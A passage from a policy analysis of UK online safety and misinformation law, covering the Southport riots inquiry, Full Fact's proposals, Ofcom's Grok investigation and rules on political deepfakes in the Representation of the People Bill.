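The conclusion is also not entirely independent support for Full Fact, which gave written evidence to the inquiry. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote an essay for the charity's 2025 annual report while the inquiry was still hearing witnesses. In the essay, *The Online Safety Act must go further*, Onwurah (2025) wrote that the platforms said they would not have behaved differently under the Act. Her committee's report, two months later, made the weaker claim that Meta, TikTok and X were unable to say whether or how the Act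 would have changed their response.

### Slowing a rumour without deleting it

The MPs wanted platforms to demote misinformation once fact checkers had identified it, so that recommendation software would show it to fewer people but the post would stay up. They also wanted platforms to assess and report on legal but harmful content. In line with Full Fact's views, they added the principle that neither government nor private companies should be "arbiters of truth".

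Demotion fits Full Fact's preference for measures short of removal, and it would give fact checkers a more important job. But in this case it would have come late, because no fact checker could have known on the first evening who the attacker was, and the name was already trending by the time the police denied it. TikTok says it removed the name from its suggested searches that same evening and from its search results the next day. A rule that platforms should not promote the unconfirmed name of a suspect might have helped more than a rule about fact-checked posts.

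X relied partly on Community Notes, which let users add context to a post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that had posted harmful or misleading content during the unrest. Only about one of the posts (0.1%) displayed a note. The group also estimated that certain right-wing figures could have earned X £27,976 a day in advertising. The MPs took such evidence as a sign that platforms may have profited from the unrest, which X, Meta and TikTok denied. The estimated revenue is tiny for a company of X's size, so it is weak evidence that money explains the slow response. This does not affect the broader argument that platforms selling advertising have a reason to promote whatever holds people's attention.

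The government's response that summer also raised a free-speech problem. It told the inquiry that it had worked with the major platforms to tackle content "contributing" to the disorder, a word that could easily cover lawful posts. Ministers may well have asked only for the removal of incitement, but the public cannot check, because a Lords amendment that would have made the government report such requests to Parliament was not adopted in 2023. The MPs' proposed crisis protocol includes "substantial and continuous engagement" between platforms and government bodies. It also asks platforms to be transparent about what they do, which would help, but Full Fact originally demanded that the government publish its side of these dealings.

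### The government's answer

Full Fact's *An Urgent Call for Action* welcomed the MPs' report and asked for crisis protocols and a rethink of the Act. The government published its reply on 17 October 2025. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), ministers and Ofcom accepted many of the conclusions, but the government rejected several of the recommendations for protecting users, including one to extend the Act explicitly to generative AI.

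In a statement quoted in Briefly's *UK MPs warn of repeat of 2024 riots*, Onwurah accused ministers of complacency about "the viral spread of legal but harmful misinformation" and said it was only a matter of time before the riots happened again.

The government's underlying reason is that it thinks the Act is adequate. Asked in May 2026 about giving Ofcom more powers over misinformation, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the Act provides "a strong, proportionate framework". In the same answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026), he praised Ofcom's power to fine companies that fail in their duties. This doesn't meet the objection, because a company that recommends a lawful rumour to millions of adults has not failed in any duty, so Ofcom can't fine it for doing so.

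In June 2026 Ofcom announced that platforms must have emergency measures ready for when dangerous content starts to spread, and a dedicated channel through which the police can reach them (Savage, 2026, *UK regulator orders social media firms to adopt measures*). The MPs had asked for a crisis protocol that would "directly address misinformation", but Ofcom's covers illegal content instead. It would have applied to the calls for arson in 2024 but would not have stopped the man in Leeds from posting the false name. It is still a real improvement in dealing with the most dangerous posts, and at least on paper it keeps the police channel away from lawful speech.

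### What Full Fact still wants

In its 2025 annual report, Full Fact repeated its view that the Act is not fit for purpose in tackling harmful misinformation. Full Fact's *Our policy calls* says the Act has "no credible plan" for misinformation beyond the narrow cases the government lists. Two of the charity's demands date back to the bill: making health misinformation a defined harm and extending risk assessments beyond illegal content.

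Full Fact can now point to a working model for risk assessments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. Full Fact complained that these harms to society were missing from the 2021 draft. An assessment of this kind could have covered how a trending list handles an unverified name after an attack, though it could not have predicted the name "Ali Al-Shakati".

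However, the European model also requires companies to mitigate the risks they assess, and a risk as vague as one to "civic discourse" could lead cautious companies to remove lawful posts, as Full Fact feared the British adult duty would. Full Fact is more careful in what it requests for the UK. It wants the wider assessments so that the government, Ofcom and researchers can evaluate new threats and adapt the law, which leaves Parliament to decide whether to add any further duty.

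The charity's request for data has a better chance of succeeding because the legislation already exists. Full Fact expects the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to lead to rules requiring online companies to provide information for independent research into online safety. It wants the government to ensure that fact checkers also receive this information, at a time when platforms are closing services that used to help them. Better data would help anyone trying to work out who saw a rumour. Outsiders studying Southport had to rely on measures like "potential reach". Giving fact checkers access raises questions about users' privacy, but it does not involve removing posts.

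Finally, Full Fact asks for a review of whether the Act can cope with the scale of harmful content online, though it has already stated its own conclusion.

### Repeal or repair

Many people judged the *Online Safety Act 2023* more harshly in the summer of 2025, when platforms began checking users' ages. MPs debated a petition to repeal it on 15 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, where they could not vote on the matter. Full Fact opposes repeal. It wants the government to improve the Act while protecting free expression, and says it took no part in the campaign for age checks because its interest was in misinformation.

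This is consistent with Full Fact's record, though it lets the charity avoid the part of the Act that ordinary users notice most. It also leaves Full Fact defending a law whose misinformation provisions it considers nearly useless. Its reasoning seems to be that the Act gives a regulator powers over companies' systems, and that this arrangement is worth keeping and could do more.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and the internet lawyer Graham Smith both fault the Act's design. They argue that platforms already have to guess whether strangers have committed crimes, and that covering more kinds of content would make them guess more often. Full Fact made much the same criticism of the false communications offence. It would answer that assessments, published requests and data access add no new guesses of this kind. That is right for those demands, but less obviously right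 for health misinformation, where someone would have to decide which claims were both false and dangerous.

Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) rejects the whole approach. The civil liberties group argues that restricting misinformation by law would probably have "grave consequences for free speech online" and invite political exploitation. The submission also examines the National Security Online Information Team, a government unit that monitors false information online. Full Fact shares the worry about officials working out of sight, but it wants Parliament to write rules for the pressure that already exists. Big Brother Watch expects any such rules to add to that pressure.

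The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into the Act's implementation and impact on 27 July 2026 and took written evidence until 21 September. Big Brother Watch submitted evidence and appeared in person on 10 November. Full Fact did not give evidence at the hearings on 3 or 10 November. The committee's *Written evidence* list had 33 submissions at the end of October, and none of the 20 most recent was from Full Fact.

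## AI-generated content and elections

The Online Safety Act has no separate rules for AI-generated misinformation. Platforms have to treat a fake video like any other post, so the Act applies only if the video is illegal or harmful to children in one of the ways the Act lists. Most AI-generated misinformation aimed at adults is neither, so platforms can handle it under their own rules.

The Online Safety Act made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without their consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the law to people who create one. But Full Fact points out in its briefing on the Representation of the People Bill, the elections bill now before Parliament, that the Online Safety Act did nothing similar for political deepfakes, in which synthetic or altered audio, images or video misrepresent a politician or candidate.

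In autumn 2025, a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He told the Commons that his "phone went hot" and that people called him names he could not repeat there, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill*. Freeman reported the video to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). Politicians can sue for defamation in such cases, but suing is expensive and the account responsible is often anonymous.

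### Grok and other chatbots

Ofcom has been able to act against AI-generated content when it is sexual. In January 2026 it learned that people were using Grok, an AI chatbot available on X, to make sexual images of real people, including children. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material are priority illegal content, so X had to assess the risk of both, take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering them, and remove them swiftly.

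The investigation originally also covered X's duties to children. Ofcom identified that accounts without age checks could still reach some age-restricted pornography under specific conditions, though this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem. On 14 October 2026 Ofcom set the children's duties aside without making findings on them, and said it would concentrate on illegal content. The illegal content part of the case was still open, and Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

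If Grok's users had instead filled X with convincing fake videos of party leaders announcing policies they did not have, Ofcom would have had no comparable case. X would have had to consider whether a foreign state was involved, but not whether the videos misled voters.

The investigation also leaves out xAI, Grok's developer, because of the Act's scope, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* reported. The Act mainly regulates search engines and services where users can encounter each other's content. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* explains that Grok began as a general chatbot and that X then embedded a version in its platform, which gave it a much wider audience. A chatbot that only answers the person typing involves no other users. One that searches the web can count as a search service. In February 2026, however, Ofcom (2026) drew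 attention to the Act's limitations over chatbots. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that these limitations restricted action against standalone chatbots even when they could produce sexual deepfakes.

Extending the Act to every chatbot would close that gap for sexual images but do very little about misinformation. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the answer is lawful, so a duty to deal with illegal content would not cover it.

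In its annual report of June 2026, Full Fact asked for duties requiring AI systems to make their sources, uncertainty and limitations clear, particularly on health, politics and finance. Large systems would also have to label AI-generated content consistently, and assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they pose, as the European Union already requires of large platforms and search engines. The charity argues that many people now get political information from chatbots and automated summaries without weighing the sources themselves. A regulator could easily check whether a chatbot shows its sources, but would find it much harder to check whether it makes its uncertainty clear, since a chatbot can be wrong without giving any sign of doubt.

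### Full Fact's evidence of harm

Full Fact's most detailed evidence on the subject is *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, supported it through its Challenge Fund. The researchers collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. People in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times.

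The researchers asked whether each item created a substantively false understanding or was only narrowly inaccurate. They put 94 items (84%) in the first group and 18 in the second. They then used a model from an earlier four-year research project to judge whether each item could cause or contribute to specific kinds of harm, such as social unrest, financial loss or damage to health.

The researchers thought 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential for such consequences, and that the other 66 had little or none. They judged that one possible outcome threatened a specific individual, eight threatened individuals in general, ten threatened a particular group or community, and 39 threatened much or all of society.

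These are judgements about what could happen. An item also counted if it might add to the cumulative effect of many similar claims, which is a reasonable way to think about propaganda but makes it hard to prove that any item is harmless. The researchers say that their dataset is a snapshot, so the 41% figure can't be taken as the share of all AI-made misinformation that is dangerous. The 112 items also come from a single period, so they can't support the summary's opening claim that more people are seeing such content "than ever before". Still, the study offers Full Fact an argument that it does not emphasise. If experts looking for harm found little potential for it in most of the items, a general rule against AI-made falsehoods would restrict a lot of content for little benefit.

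The 2026 report adds a YouGov poll of UK adults from the end of March. Only 3% said it was very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated, and 66% thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation. Of the four in five who were concerned about political misinformation, 48% said it had damaged their trust in political institutions over the past year, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected how likely they were to vote.

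The poll is weak evidence that misinformation put a fifth of adults off voting, which would be serious if true. Pollsters asked only people who were already worried, and people are not good judges of why they do things. The poll also cannot separate the effect of false content from the effect of hearing, from Full Fact among others, that false content is everywhere.

### Whether it changes votes

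In November 2026 the Free Speech Union published *Misinformation about Misinformation*, a report by David Rose. According to *Misinformation, not an issue, not increasing, and no influence* (Counter Disinformation Project, 2026), written by a critic of the group, Rose argues that misinformation has not increased and does not affect public opinion, and that the government's plans are among the gravest threats to free speech since Charles I. This hostile summary may well make his argument cruder than it is. In its own evidence to MPs, the Free Speech Union made the more careful claim that the MPs' inquiry seemed to presuppose harm "far exceeding what is empirically demonstrated".

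The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen reviewed the research for The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that supports free speech. He concluded in *Empowering Audiences Against Misinformation Through ‘Prebunking’* (2023) that misinformation can change people's views, but that its impact is often limited because specific attitudes are rooted in larger worldviews. Before the 2024 general election, many people expected deepfakes to play a decisive role. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute said afterwards that there was no evidence AI had affected the result, according to PoliticsHome, though researchers remained concerned that people were losing confidence in what was real.

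Evidence on the other side is mostly about reach. PoliticsHome also cites research by the non-profit group Reset Tech, which found more than 150 YouTube channels promoting anti-Labour narratives, some with fabrications. The channels produced over 56,000 videos and received almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, or about 21,000 views per video. These figures don't show how many viewers were British voters or whether any of them changed their minds.

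The Free Speech Union is right that nobody has shown AI-made misinformation swinging a British election, but that doesn't show that it can't. Petersen's explanation is about attitudes, and some fakes could affect a vote without changing anyone's attitudes. In October 2025 a fake video claimed that Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from the Irish presidential election. A supporter who believed it could have stayed at home without thinking any less of her. Connolly won, so the video did not decide that contest, but a similar one might matter in a constituency where a few hundred votes separate the candidates. Full Fact wants both rules about specific deceptions close to an election and a general duty to protect public debate. The risk from videos like this supports the rules much more strongly than the general duty.

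### What Full Fact wants from the elections bill

The Representation of the People Bill would give 16- and 17-year-olds the vote and change the rules on donations, campaign material and electoral offences. Full Fact sees it as a chance to fill gaps that the Online Safety Act left on elections. In its briefing, Full Fact complains that the bill omits two measures that were in the government's own policy paper of July 2025: a code of conduct against intentionally misleading campaigns, and a requirement for some campaign material to name the party it supports.

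Full Fact's most far-reaching request is an amendment to the Online Safety Act that would require the largest companies to identify any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" of their services on civic discourse, elections and public security, and to take proportionate measures against them under a code of practice. The charity also wants two election offences to become priority offences, which platforms have to act against proactively. One is undue influence, which includes forcing someone to vote a particular way.

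The other is section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983. A person breaks it by making or publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the election result. Someone who believed the statement on reasonable grounds has a defence. Full Fact says it is unclear whether the offence covers fabricated audio and video, and wants the government to publish guidance or, if necessary, change the law.

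The briefing proposes that certain campaigners who use deepfakes to manipulate a politician's voice or image should have to label the material with the name of the promoter and the party they are promoting, or face a civil penalty. In 2024, a parliamentary committee on national security went further, asking the next government to consider making it illegal to create a harmful political deepfake.

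Full Fact also wants a single public library of political adverts, and regulation to prevent misinformation in them. The library is easy to defend because it would show voters and journalists what campaigns are telling different groups, without restricting what campaigns can say. Regulating the content of adverts is harder to defend, because someone would have to rule on disputed claims about tax or hospital waiting times during a campaign, and the losing side would surely call the ruling political.

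The last major proposal is a system for dealing with information incidents. In 2021, Full Fact asked for a public election protocol modelled on Canada's, under which a panel of senior civil servants decides whether a threat to an election is serious enough to tell voters about. In 2022, it wanted Ofcom to take charge of information incidents more generally. By June 2026, it wanted a new statutory body, an Information Resilience Unit, to do this instead, using a national framework with thresholds for action set in advance. Full Fact also wants major platforms and AI systems to keep their own crisis plans and to make reliable information more prominent at defined times of high risk.

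Setting thresholds in advance is a sensible safeguard, because officials could not then declare an incident just because a story embarrassed ministers. But a unit that decides when public confusion has become an emergency would hold considerable power. Given Full Fact's own complaints about censorship-by-proxy, the unit's dealings with platforms would probably need to be published too.

### A fake video two days before polling

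Suppose an anonymous account posts a realistic fake video in which a parliamentary candidate says she will support closing the town's hospital. Thousands of residents believe the video and share it.

The residents have committed no offence under present law. They don't know that the video is false, so section 179 does not apply to them, and reasonably believing it to be real would protect them under section 106. The person who made the video knows it is false but wants the candidate to lose votes, which is not psychological or physical harm, so section 179 does not apply to that person either. Unless a foreign power is involved, only section 106 could apply. A lie about the candidate's hospital plans is more naturally about her politics than her personal conduct, although a prosecutor could argue that faking her speech misrepresents both. The platform can probably leave every copy up if its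 terms allow it.

Full Fact asks for the section 106 offence to expressly include AI-generated and manipulated content. This would settle whether the offence covers fabricated video, but it might not settle whether it covers lies about policy. The Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that looked into the safety of candidates, recommended considering an extension of the offence beyond personal character and conduct. Full Fact cites this recommendation but does not itself request the extension.

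Even if the maker had clearly broken section 106, the residents would still have a defence. A platform judges whether a post is illegal partly by what the person posting it seems to have known, so it could find the original illegal and the residents' copies lawful. In practice, it would probably use software to find matching videos and delete them all. That would stop the fake quickly but also remove lawful posts, possibly including some that showed the video to warn people about it.

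The broader duty on civic discourse would avoid this problem because it does not depend on anyone committing a crime. The platform could stop recommending the video, or put the candidate's denial beside it, no matter who had shared it. Full Fact prefers this kind of response, and it seems the best of the proposals for this video. But the duty's wording is as vague as that of the European duty, so a cautious company might also demote ordinary campaigning.

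A labelling rule would achieve nothing here, because an anonymous hoaxer would ignore it. The advert library would help only if somebody had paid to promote the video. An official warning could reach voters without any posts being removed, but a panel on the Canadian model might decide that a hoax in one constituency was too minor to justify a warning. Any official who did step in would be taking a candidate's side two days before the vote, even if they were right to do so.

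### The bill in Parliament

In oral evidence in March 2026, Chris Morris told the MPs examining the bill that it "falls significantly short of its original aims", according to Full Fact (2026). The charity gave the bill some credit for strengthening the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers and for extending the rules that require online campaign material to say who is behind it. The Commons considered the bill again on 2 September, according to Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), and it then went to the Lords.

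Peers debated political deepfakes in committee on 30 November. Several called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates, and the Labour peer Baroness Hazarika cited the Freeman and Connolly videos. The government refused. According to Mortimer, its reason was that there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

That is a good reason not to make platforms find and remove every AI-generated video, but a poor reason not to punish people who knowingly make deceptive ones. Establishing that George Freeman had not joined Reform UK did not require detection software, and a law could apply to videos that misrepresent someone, whatever tool produced them. The government's point is an even weaker objection to Full Fact's labels, because campaigners know when they have altered a video, although enforcement would be harder if they denied it.

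The previous government had a different reason for not legislating. In May 2024 a minister told the Lords, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 8th May 2024* (2024), that offences including foreign interference and false communications "already address" the use of deepfakes to maliciously influence elections. The hospital video shows that these offences do so only in part. Freeman wants a remedy for everyone whose identity is stolen in this way, which would suit his case better than any election offence. No election was under way when his video appeared, so even Full Fact's version of section 106 would probably not have helped him.

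Some peers want to go further than Full Fact on advertising. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, proposed by Lord Doyle, would extend the ban on political adverts on television and radio to online video and audio services, and Ofcom would enforce it. The Lords had not considered it by late November. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* page lists three more committee days, on 9, 14 and 16 December. Peers who want a law on deepfakes can try again at the Lords report stage, when votes on amendments are more common.
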